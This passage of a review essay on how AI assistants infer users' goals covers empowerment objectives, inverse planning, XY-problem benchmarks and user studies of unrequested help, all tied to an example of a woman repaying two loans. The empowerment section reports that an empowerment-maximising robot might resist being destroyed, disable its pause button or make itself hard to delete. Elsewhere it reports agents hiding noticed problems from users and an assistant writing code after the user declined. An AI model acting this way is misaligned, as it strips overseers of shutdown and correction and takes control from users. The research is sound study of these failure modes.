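3. Multiply these probabilities together and keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

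Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05. The running product is 0.9, then 0.72, 0.65 and 0.03. With the user study's threshold of 1/16, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method needs no ratings from users.

Eighteen people took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used the same small Llama model. One had the new training, while the other had no extra training and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

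| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for the trained assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Participants also ranked its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.24). By these averages, each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and about 21 from the other. They may mainly have liked being interrupted less. The study didn't measure whether participants had more control over the finished program.

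Brevity doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit. Ellis and colleagues also ran simulations on 554 problems, with a language model playing the programmer. Their method led to correct programs more often than limiting suggestions to 10 or 20 tokens, or training on continuations of fixed or random length. With the small Llama model, its success rate was more than double that of the best alternative. All the problems came from programming competitions, so the results may not carry over to ordinary software.

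Predictability is also a poor guide to importance. The wording of a comment is hard to predict but rarely matters, while Ana's payment on the small loan matters to her and soon becomes easy to predict. Ellis and colleagues suggest that assistants could take predictable actions automatically. An assistant that did this for Ana would keep paying the small loan, whether she was repaying her brother or had mixed up the interest rates. It would follow her plan without the permission the consent rule requires.

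### Counting the goals within reach

The 2005 definition of empowerment doesn't mention goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power in terms of goals, but their measure doesn't depend on which goal a person has. For each goal on a broad list, their robot estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred settings, it squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2, so someone who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. Because squaring favours reliability, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth 0.

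The robot maximises this measure only "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest. Heitzig and Potham expect any measure to miss something important about power, and a robot that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice whatever the measure left out. In a small simulated test, a locked door separated a person from a goal the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

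*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised measure from axioms and works out how a robot using it would probably behave. The robot would make binding commitments so that people could plan around it, and limit the number of options it gave them because people make mistakes. Suppose someone faced with k options picks the one they want with probability e²/(e² + k − 1). By the revised measure, two options give them 0.63 bits of power, six give 1.09, and twenty give only 0.65. Under the 2005 definition, twenty options would give them 4.3 bits.

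The robot would also ask for confirmation. If someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delay makes them slightly worse off, asking once raises the chance of the right result, discounted for delay, from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly. Confirmation would help Ana if she had picked the wrong payee, but not if she had the rates the wrong way round, because she would confirm the mistake.

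### Both schedules and an easy switch

An assistant that takes the fourth position would show Ana both repayment schedules, with the rates, the total costs and the date each loan ends. It would leave last month's payee selected and let her change it with one tap. It wouldn't recommend either schedule, but it would remind her that she probably can't get a payment back. With her permission, it could also look for options she doesn't have, for instance by asking the bank whether she could take back an early repayment within a few weeks.

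This would help whichever explanation of her payments was true. Ana could notice a mistake about the rates, correct a wrong payee, or go on repaying her brother without anyone treating her plan as a problem. But someone who barely glances at the two schedules may miss a mistake they would have caught with a plain warning.

### When closing options is the plan

Limiting the menu takes account of people who choose badly from long lists, but some people want fewer options even when they can handle more. The hovering copilot shows how an assistant can go wrong by keeping options open, since every landing ends the flight. Ana likewise can choose which lender gets her money only until she pays it, so an assistant that considered only next month's options would have a reason to advise her never to pay anyone. Looking further ahead makes that advice less likely, because each month she delays paying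 250 euros toward the large loan costs her 5 euros.

Looking further ahead doesn't help if the person wants to close off options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. They don't want assistants to discourage people from having children. Ana might promise to repay her brother by month 5 and ask her bank to make the standing order impossible to change. Her empowerment over the next two months would fall from 2 bits to 0, but she would have the arrangement she wanted.

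A defender can reply that binding oneself is also an option, and that an assistant would take it away by refusing to help Ana do it. Heitzig and Potham's robot may delay an irreversible order by asking for confirmation, but it eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could not reach the goal behind the order. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also allows goals that concern a whole course of events, such as never entering a room. Ana's goal could be that her brother can rely on his money throughout. This reply seems good as long as the designer's list includes such goals.

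But the robot would not always do what people wanted. Heitzig and Potham expect it to give people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they most probably won't harm themselves, because injury would reduce their later power. Withholding those means for people's own good can be paternalistic. The robot would also usually prevent people from destroying it, and might disable its pause button if it thought people depended on the robot. An assistant built on the same principle might make itself hard for Ana to delete because she could do less without it.

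Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot produces them only when they increase human power by its own measure. That offers little reassurance if the measure is wrong. They want independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

### What the designer still has to assume

These methods mostly avoid guessing a person's goal, but designers still have to decide which outcomes count as different. If Ana pays the small loan and then the large one, her balances after two months differ by only a few euros from what they would be in the reverse order. Under empowerment, these are two separate outcomes, as distinct as paying only the small loan and paying only the large one. If the colours are part of the state, an app with a fixed repayment order and 64 colour schemes would give her 6 bits of empowerment, while one with two possible orders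 and a single colour scheme would give her 1.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. An assistant that maximises empowerment can choose to give a person broad influence over irrelevant things instead of an interface that lets them reach every goal they might have. Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether the controls match their labels. If the assistant always paid the loan Ana had not chosen, she would still have four distinct outcomes over two months, so her empowerment would still be 2 bits. Measures based on reaching goals would detect the fault, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

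A different problem with effective empowerment is that it doesn't count options the user never takes. If Ana always pays the small loan, her choice of payee carries no information and contributes 0 bits, whether or not she could switch. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment could therefore remove her ability to switch without lowering its score. The 2005 definition would count that ability even if she never used it, but is very hard to compute in a realistic setting.

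Heitzig and Potham's measure needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, and both can be wrong. Counting all goals equally is also a value judgment. Ana could use an extra 400 euros for many purposes, while repaying her brother early serves only a few. An assistant that added up the goals within her reach could therefore favour the large loan without asking what she wanted. It might leave the choice to her, since taking it away would also reduce her power, but it would have a reason to steer her towards that loan.

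The earlier methods also relied on assumptions. Du and colleagues rewarded their copilot for landing, so they assumed the player wanted to land, but not where. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment in assistance as a proxy for the person's reward, and their assistant relies on a model of what people usually write next. These assumptions are still weaker than attributing one particular goal to Ana. Some errors also do less harm, because an assistant with a poor list of goals can still leave both loans available to her.

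Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot starts by treating all goals alike and gradually gives more weight to those the person seems to have. The faster it learns, the more it resembles the assistant in an assistance game. If Ana told it about her brother, it could use that information without ruling out other goals. But if it inferred her priorities from her payments, it could make the same errors as the assistant in the third position.

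### Whose options?

Giving one person more control can leave another with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions influenced future states less than they would have with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 generated layouts.

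| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it increased the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the empowering assistant did much less damage in the last two. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowering assistant planned around a bystander who moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. Even so, it sometimes left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user.

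Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They weighted both people equally and point out that nobody knows the correct weights.

Keeping Ana's options open could also leave her brother uncertain whether he will get his money in month 5 or month 24. Heitzig and Potham's measure protects people with little power. In the 2025 version, reducing one person from 1 bit of power to 0 outweighs any gain to someone who already has at least 1 bit. This could protect the brother only if the assistant measured his power too, and in Ana's bank records he appears only as a payee.

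## Can a system tell a mistake from a reason it does not know?

Ana's bank record doesn't show why she pays the small loan first, but an assistant can reason backwards from her payments using what cognitive scientists call inverse planning. It starts with an assumption about how people choose, then works out which goals and beliefs would make the observed behaviour likely. Inferences from such models tend to match those of human observers, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

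### Three explanations of one payment

Suppose the assistant considers the three explanations in the table. The private reason may be one the assistant has not thought of. If Ana knows the rates and wants to pay as little as possible, she would pay the small loan only by a slip, such as picking the wrong payee. The starting probabilities and the chances of paying the small loan are invented.

| Explanation | Before any payment | Chance of paying the small loan | After one payment | After two payments |
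|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has the rates the wrong way round | 30% | 95% | 57% | about 60% |
| She has a private reason | 20% | 95% | 38% | about 40% |
| She knows the rates and wants to pay as little as possible | 50% | 5% | 5% | under 1% |

To update after a payment, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that payment. This gives 0.285, 0.19 and 0.025, which add up to 0.5. Dividing each by 0.5 gives 57%, 38% and 5%.

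The second payment practically rules out a slip, but it doesn't help the assistant tell a false belief from a private reason. Both would lead to the same payments, so the odds between them stay at three to two. Later payments wouldn't change those odds, even if the assistant watched until Ana had paid off the small loan. If she set up a standing order, the second payment isn't evidence against a slip either, because her bank would repeat the slip every month.

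The starting probabilities therefore matter a great deal. If the designer had put 45% on a false belief and 5% on a private reason, the assistant would be about 90% sure after one payment that Ana was mistaken, counting slips as mistakes. That is enough for it to move her money under the third position's thresholds. The extra confidence would come entirely from the designer's starting probabilities, because the payment would be the same.

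### What one question can do

The assistant could ask Ana which loan charges more interest, which avoids prying into her family. Suppose she names the small loan 95% of the time if she has the rates reversed, and 5% of the time otherwise. If she names the small loan after her first payment, the chance that she holds this false belief rises from 57% to about 96%. If she names the large one, that chance falls to about 7%, the chance of a private reason rises to about 83%, and the rest is the chance of a slip.

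It can fail, though, if Ana has the rates wrong and also owes the money to her brother. She would then name the small loan, and the assistant might wrongly conclude that she would want to switch.

The assistant can handle this case by telling Ana the rates. She would probably switch her payments if she wanted to save money, but carry on if she was repaying her brother. If she reads the message and her next payment still goes to the small loan, the chance that she has a private reason rises from 38% to about 92%. If one message in five goes unread and the assistant can't tell whether she read this one, the chance rises only to about 73%. The assistant therefore needs some sign that she has seen the figures before it concludes from her payment that she has a private reason.

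### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Ana's case might seem hard only because the assistant has seen so little of her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty would remain if it had seen everything. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, and wants to split that behaviour into a goal and a planner, meaning whatever turns the person's goals into actions. The planner includes all their biases and errors. The argument runs as follows:

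1. Behaviour reveals only the goal and the planner combined. Any pair that produces the right behaviour fits the evidence.
2. For any goal at all, some planner fits. One that ignores the goal and simply does what the person does will always work, so behaviour can't rule out a single goal.
3. The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair that the shortest computer program can describe. But some absurd pairs are about as short as any can be, because they contain little beyond the behaviour itself.
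4. A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, since it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.
5. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore can't separate a person's goal from its exact opposite.

Ana might want nothing and pay by reflex. She might want exactly the payments she makes and be perfectly rational. Or she might want to waste as much money as possible and be hopeless at it. All three explanations fit everything she will ever do. An observer who makes no further assumptions can't protect her by being cautious either. Whatever it does for her, some goal that fits her behaviour would make the loss at least half as bad as the worst possible loss.

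The fourth step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, on the grounds that human biases are complex and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of them. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the sensible pair was the shortest. They answer that such a language would be contrived.

Their result doesn't make inference hopeless. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they determine what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely. Even a mild one, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the explanation that Ana longs to waste money. Other researchers model particular biases, such as giving too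 much weight to the near future, and estimate them together with the person's preferences.

People don't agree on all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who decides what counts as a financial mistake therefore takes a side on questions Ana may answer differently.

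Asking Ana doesn't avoid the theorem either, because her reply is more behaviour that the assistant has to interpret. It must assume that she understood the question and answered sincerely. Almost everyone would grant that assumption, but people agree much less about how much a sister should pay to settle a family debt early. Evidence about what Ana has seen also helps. If she opened a letter yesterday that stated both rates, she is less likely to have a false belief about them, even before the assistant considers any payments.

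### People who don't think far enough ahead

Ana might also know both rates and want to save money but not have worked out the totals. An observer who assumes that people either plan perfectly or make random slips will misread her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that a person examines a limited number of possible next situations, follows a promising partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Their observer keeps many guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As the person acts, it extends these guesses and discards those that predicted the actions badly.

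This lets the observer recognise a goal the person will never reach. In one maze, the gems lie behind locked doors and each key opens a single door. A player uses their first key to get closer to the blue gem, without realising that they needed two other keys, and can no longer get it. The method still infers that they wanted the blue gem. In a pilot with eight people, its guesses correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumes random errors in individual moves.

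After three quarters of the moves, the method ranked the true goal first in 74% of maze problems with three possible goals, and in 91% of word-building problems with five. When real people supplied the moves, it did so in 79% of maze problems and 73% of word problems. The method remained fairly accurate with simulated players who planned differently than it assumed. In the maze, its accuracy rose to 90% for players who judged distances better, but fell to 53% for players who gave up planning sooner. In the word puzzle, it fell to 43% for players who judged their progress crudely.

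Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that they gave the observer a short list of final goals, while people have endlessly many goals and pursue some only as steps towards others. Their planners fail by not looking far enough ahead, but Ana could look ahead perfectly and still pay the wrong loan if she had confused the interest rates.

### When the user's picture of the task is wrong

Caglar and Sreedharan (2024) address users' false beliefs in *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry*. Their assistant keeps two models of the task, one for what the user believes and one for what it takes to be true. It estimates how likely the user is to be following a plan that would succeed in the user's model but fail in its own. Listing every such plan would take too long, so the assistant merges the two models into a single planning problem, with a marker that switches on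 when a step would fail in the assistant's model. Existing goal-recognition software can then estimate how likely the user is to be heading for an outcome in which the marker is on.

The assistant then searches for the smallest set of facts that would steer the user away from every plan that would fail. In Caglar and Sreedharan's example, someone walks through a kitchen to switch on one of two ovens, unaware that oil has spilled in front of the right one. A one-way door leads to the right side. Until the person goes through it, the assistant has no more reason to think they are making a mistake than to think they aren't. A warning after that would keep them off the oil but leave them trapped, unable to reach either oven. So the assistant should warn them before they go through, while it is still unsure. It should also keep quiet if they are heading for the left oven, because needless warnings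 teach people to ignore it.

Ana's loans also involve a step that is hard to undo, though a less serious one. Her first payment already costs her about 95 euros, which she probably can't get back, so there is little point in waiting for certainty.

But her plan is valid in Caglar and Sreedharan's sense, because it clears both loans. The method would flag it only if the assistant gave her a stricter goal, such as repaying everything for less than 6,000 euros. The method also assumes that the assistant's model is more accurate than Ana's, which is reasonable for interest rates but not for what she owes her brother.

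An assistant can go just as wrong when the user's instruction sounds complete. A tourist asks for a route to an art museum, and the assistant, knowing that some roads are closed, sends them by metro. The tourist has never heard of the metro. They assumed any route would cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they wanted to see, so they didn't mention it. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues call a point a bottleneck if the user believes every path to the goal passes through it. Their assistant works out which bottlenecks the user might have in mind, checks which of them it can include, and asks as few questions as it can about the rest. They assume that users recognise what they wanted when asked, and answer truthfully.

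Suppose Ana asks for the cheapest way to clear her debts, assuming that any sensible plan would repay her brother's loan of only 1,000 euros within a few months. The cheapest plan makes him wait until month 24. Ana isn't mistaken about her goal, but taking her instruction literally leads the assistant to a plan she doesn't want. The assistant should ask whether the small loan has to be repaid by a certain date.

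A user may also leave something out because they expect the system to behave differently from how it actually does. In *Goal Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan describe someone who asks a robot for tea and tells it to use a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb, and if its only goal were to make tea, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. Instead, it works out what the kitchen would look like if the user's plan had succeeded. That result must include everything the user wants, but it also includes irrelevant details, such as where the ladder ended up, so the robot asks questions to tell them apart. Asking "is that all you need?" wouldn't work, because people don't think to specify that tea should contain water.

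Ana might similarly tell the assistant to pay 250 euros a month to the small loan, expecting it to move on to the large one afterwards. If the assistant stops in month 5 because it has no further instructions, it has followed her words but missed the outcome she expected. It could find the missing step by imagining her plan carried out as she expected, but this would not show whether she cared about the order of the loans.

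### What language models notice

Programmers call it an XY problem when someone asks how to do X but needs Y, like a person who asks how to drive in a screw with a hammer. Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 8,115 such questions in *XYBench* and put them to five language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the questions from real people, they compared the models' replies with human ones. Another language model did the grading.

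| | Stack Overflow (programming) | Other Stack Exchange sites | Everyday questions collected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models identified the misconception | 47–60% | 46–63% | 45–52% |
| People identified it | 79–81% | 88–90% | 79% |
| Models' replies focused on the underlying goal | 35–41% | 23–32% | 29–36% |
| People's replies did | 52–55% | 57–60% | 82% |

The comparison probably overstates how well people spot misconceptions. The researchers found the questions on the two sets of websites by searching for discussions that mentioned an XY problem, so somebody had usually spotted the misconception already. A reply that recommended only the better approach could also count as identifying the misconception, even if it didn't explain it.

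The models did much better when they only had to choose between a literal reply and one that addressed the misconception, picking the second for 71% to 84% of the Stack Overflow questions. Telling them the person's real goal in advance also helped them focus on it, but most still fell short of the human replies. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is only part of the difficulty, and that models often fail to act on a goal that conflicts with the request.

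*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a similar gap in agents that carry out tasks. It added confident but misleading user suggestions to tasks from six existing benchmarks. In simulated customer service, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 85.6 to 53.8 and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 89.2 to 79.2. The largest relative drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks.

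In the customer service tests, the agents recognised the problem in their written reasoning in about 92% of cases on average. But the three Gemini models didn't tell the user about it in 23% to 34% of those cases, although the simulated user would have accepted the correction. A general instruction to watch for XY problems reduced the drop in scores but didn't remove it. An assistant that noticed Ana's interest rates might likewise pay the small loan without mentioning them.

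However, these benchmarks don't test whether an assistant wrongly challenges sound plans. Wu and colleagues made every added suggestion wrong, and Yerukola and colleagues filtered out questions that a literal answer would serve better. An assistant that always distrusted its users could score well on both, but it would badger Ana about her brother. A fairer test would include both mistaken users and users with good but unstated reasons, and would count the mistakes an assistant missed and the sound plans it challenged.

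### Guessing why people do things

Some researchers want assistants to infer people's motives as well as their immediate goals. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer for several days. A language model describes what the person did, groups each day's descriptions into possible motives, and then combines these across days. One observation can support several conclusions. A pile of administrative tasks, for example, might suggest overcommitment if the person is also volunteering for extra work, or procrastination if they have more important work unfinished.

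Nine participants made 174 ratings of statements about themselves, some from this system and some from an earlier one that mostly records facts and preferences. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, and the old ones averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the new statements averaged 1.30 and the old ones 1.72. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but nine people are too few to show that the deeper statements are just as accurate.

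Another 12 people rated 140 actions that an agent proposed for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

The participants judged accuracy themselves, and people can be wrong about their own motives. One participant accepted a statement that they pursued several commitments without a clear focus, which must be true of many people. The researchers could have checked for this by mixing in statements inferred from somebody else's screen. Several participants said the system had told them something they had never put into words. If so, they may have agreed partly because the statement was persuasive.

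Some errors concerned values more than facts. The system treated it as a problem that one participant cooked with friends when he also had research to do. He agreed that the two competed for his time, and briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray, but he did not agree that he should cook less. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism. Such a system might correctly infer that Ana feels guilty about owing her brother money, and then treat the guilt as the problem to fix.

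### What this means for the four positions

Under the consent rule, Ana's past payments are poor evidence of what she would agree to, because she could have made them because of a false belief or for a private reason. This supports asking her instead of waiting for her to raise the subject, since watching her in silence will never show which explanation is right.

This supports the second position most. Telling Ana the rates corrects a false belief if she has one, and her next payment then shows whether she had another reason. The assistant doesn't have to decide beforehand which explanation is true, but it must send the message. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that developers should test separately whether the assistant notices the problem and whether it tells the user.

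A difficulty for the third position is that, with the starting probabilities in the table, Ana's payments alone never make the assistant confident enough to move her money. Her answer to a question could, but if she can answer, the assistant can tell her the rates and let her decide. An override based on inference is therefore hard to justify unless the assistant already knows what she wants and can't reach her.

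An assistant that takes the fourth position would show Ana when each loan ends, which could also reveal an unstated wish like the tourist's. It should still state the rates plainly, in case she has them reversed.

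## Do people take unrequested help as help or as interference?

Suppose the assistant correctly works out that Ana has mixed up the two interest rates. She needs the right figures, but she may not want them from software that has been reading her bank statements. Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues argue in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) that designers confuse needing help with wanting it when they build systems that infer when to help.

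Some of their examples involve older and disabled people. Offering an older passenger a seat is considerate, but it can imply that they are too frail to stand. Guiding a visually impaired person without asking may get them where they are going, but it takes over something they were doing for themselves. People also refuse help because of what accepting it would imply about them. Some don't think of themselves as disabled or less independent than before, and some want to show themselves and others that they can manage. Someone who would like larger text may leave the setting off if it is labeled "for the visually impaired".

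Renaming the setting would probably be enough for the person who wants larger text, but no rewording would help a passenger who wants to stand. Ana's assistant could likewise avoid a heading that would put her off, such as "Help for people struggling with debt", but a better heading won't change her mind if she wants to sort out her debts by herself.

Seymour and colleagues give no figures on how often people refuse help for these reasons. The idea of respect also doesn't settle what the assistant should do. On the Kantian view they describe, the assistant must not override Ana's choice even if she is mistaken about her own interests. They contrast this with care respect, which means responding to a person's particular needs. Someone could take care respect as a reason to try to meet a need against the person's stated wishes, though Seymour and colleagues add that its advocates don't favour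 paternalism as such.

### Robot arms and a heavy table

Robotics researchers encountered this problem in shared control, where a person steers a robot arm while the robot predicts what they are reaching for and adds its own movement to theirs. In 2015, Shervin Javdani and colleagues compared a robot that predicted one goal before helping with one that could help while several goals were still possible. People finished faster and steered less with the second robot, but their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between finishing quickly and keeping control.

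In 2020, Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked people with impaired mobility about robots that feed them. Participants did not prefer a partly autonomous robot to one with little autonomy, which gives reason to question the assumption that people who need more help also want more automation.

Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot that tried to change how people did a task. In experiments published from 2016, a person and a robot had to turn a table to carry it through a door, and one way of turning it worked better. The robot started with the better way, estimated from the person's responses how willing they were to adapt, and switched to the person's way if they kept resisting. Teams performed better with this robot than with one that only adapted to the person, and people still trusted it.

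In a 2018 follow-up, the robot could also speak. Telling people what to do was the most effective way to get them to adapt, and they kept trusting the robot. When the robot explained its actions, many participants doubted the explanation. This is a problem for the second position, which relies on giving reasons, but Ana can at least check the interest rates against her own loan agreements.

The comparison with Ana is also limited because someone holding the other end of a table feels the robot turning it and can resist at once, whereas Ana would get no such physical signal if the assistant changed her payee.

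### Assistants that interrupt programmers

More recent experiments on unrequested help often involve programming, partly because the assistant can see the work in progress. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students two 20-minute coding sessions in random order, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with an assistant that also made suggestions unasked. They compared three versions of this assistant. The most persistent version waited 5 seconds between rounds of suggestions instead of 20, and showed five at a time instead of three.

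| Version of the assistant | Gain in share of tests passed, compared with the chatbot | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional suggestions | 18 points | 90% |
| Occasional suggestions, with a preview of the changed code | 12.1 points | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 11.6 points | 47% |

Students passed more tests with every version of the assistant, but fewer than half of those who received frequent suggestions preferred them to the chatbot. They described the assistant as distracting and annoying.

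But the improvement may not have come from the assistant speaking first. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the new assistants could see the students' code, and one student gave this as a reason for preferring the new kind. A fairer test would show the code to both kinds and let only one start a conversation.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues had 18 programmers try three versions of an assistant that could edit their code directly. The first mostly waited for requests. The second acted unprompted without showing where it was working. The third also acted unprompted, but had its own visible cursor and could hold conversations beside the relevant code. Participants rated their disruptiveness at 1.56, 4.61 and 3.78 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference between the two unprompted versions could be due to chance.

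Participants needed about 19 seconds to make sense of each response from the versions of the assistant that offered help unprompted, compared with 34.5 seconds when the assistant mostly waited to be asked, but they didn't finish the tasks any faster. Several felt that they were losing control of the work or that the code was no longer really theirs. One recalled the assistant asking which of them should write a line. The participant said they would do it themselves, but the assistant replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line.

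The timing of an offer also seems to matter. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, recorded 229 offers of help to professional developers during five days of ordinary work. Developers opened 52% of the offers that came just after they had committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They opened 46% after giving the editor's AI an unclear instruction, but only 31% after rejecting an edit it had proposed. After rejecting an edit, they actively dismissed 62% of the offers, and one participant compared them to advertisements.

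The researchers had treated a rejected edit as a sign that the developer might still need help, but most developers apparently just wanted to get on with their work. If Ana turns down a new repayment schedule, an assistant that immediately offers her another will probably do no better. By the same reasoning, it is better to warn her when she sits down to review her accounts than in the middle of another task, provided the review comes before her next payment.

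The percentages for rejected edits are based on only 39 offers, and developers who opened a suggestion did not necessarily agree with it. Only 27% of the 15 developers surveyed considered the suggestions reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Two of the researchers work for JetBrains, which makes the editor.

Unrequested help should also be easy to refuse. When Kuo and colleagues tested an early version, developers found it intrusive that the chat opened by itself, so the researchers switched to a small notice that people could dismiss or ignore. One developer still found dismissing it annoying. Several of Chen's students wanted to switch unrequested suggestions on and off themselves.

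Another way to reduce unwanted interruptions is to show only the suggestions someone is likely to accept. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a filter that predicts this from the programmer's habits, the project and the surrounding code before a suggestion appears. Such a filter may suit routine code suggestions, but it could harm Ana. If she usually ignores messages about money, it would hold back the one about her interest rates, which she most needs to see.

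### Who sets the timer

An assistant that speaks first often has to guess what a pause means. Participants in a study by Pu and colleagues said that when they stopped typing for a while, they were usually thinking hard, and that they preferred to try to solve the problem before asking for help. The researchers had assumed that inactive programmers had little on their minds and would be easy to interrupt.

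Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, let people choose how long a pause should last before the AI stepped in. They recruited 66 people to solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles out of the way of a red car. Each puzzle started with a budget of 3 dollars, which fell by a cent a second and by another 5 cents for every move the AI made. Players received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

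The researchers divided the players into three groups of 22. One group had no AI, and another could press a button for help. Before each puzzle, players in the third group chose how long they had to be inactive before the AI took over and how many moves it would make. Both groups with AI could stop it partway through.

Players with the button and players with the timer made similar progress and had similar amounts of money left. Neither group got significantly further than the players without AI, who kept more money than the timer group. But players with the timer seemed to like the help more, rating its helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for the button.

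That difference was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.097), but it became significant when Luo and colleagues controlled for how often people had used the help (p = 0.028) or how much progress they had made (p = 0.039). Some caution is needed with these adjustments because the timer may have affected how often people got help. The safest conclusion is that people didn't mind the timer and may have preferred it.

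Pu's participants objected when the assistant interrupted their pauses, whereas Luo's were content with much the same thing. The experiments differ in too many ways for us to be sure why, but it may be because Luo's players had chosen the length of the pause and the amount of help. They didn't request help at the moment it arrived, but they had authorised it in advance. Ana would be doing the same if she set rules for her assistant.

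People also differ in when they want help, so a single default would suit only some of them. Among the players without AI, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves systematically said they would prefer to ask for help, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error wanted it to appear after failed attempts.

### A hint or a finished answer

People appear to care as much about whether help leaves them something to do as about who starts the exchange. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 330 pupils at three Chinese secondary schools how an AI maths tutor should respond when they got stuck. About 66% wanted hints so they could keep thinking, and only 3% wanted the correct answer.

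Most pupils were open to unrequested help. If the tutor could detect that they were stuck, 52% wanted it to start with a small hint and gradually give more help. Another 20% welcomed proactive reminders or assistance, 24% wanted help only when they asked, and 3% rejected unprompted help altogether.

They were more divided about what the tutor should observe. About 75% would let it use their problem-solving steps and 73% their common mistakes, but only 55% would let it use how long they had been stuck and 35% whether they were paying attention. Only 23% wanted help when they were distracted, and many already had their own remedies, such as taking a break.

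Ana might draw a similar line. She could reasonably welcome a comparison of her two loans, which uses information about the task, much as checking a pupil's working does. She could also reasonably object if the assistant inferred from her messages that she feels guilty about her brother, which is closer to monitoring her attention.

Li and colleagues measured what pupils said they wanted but did not observe their behaviour. A pupil who chooses hints on a questionnaire may still want the answer when working late at night. But Luo also found a preference for partial help. Of the 22 players without AI, 15 said they would have liked small nudges or clues, often just a single move.

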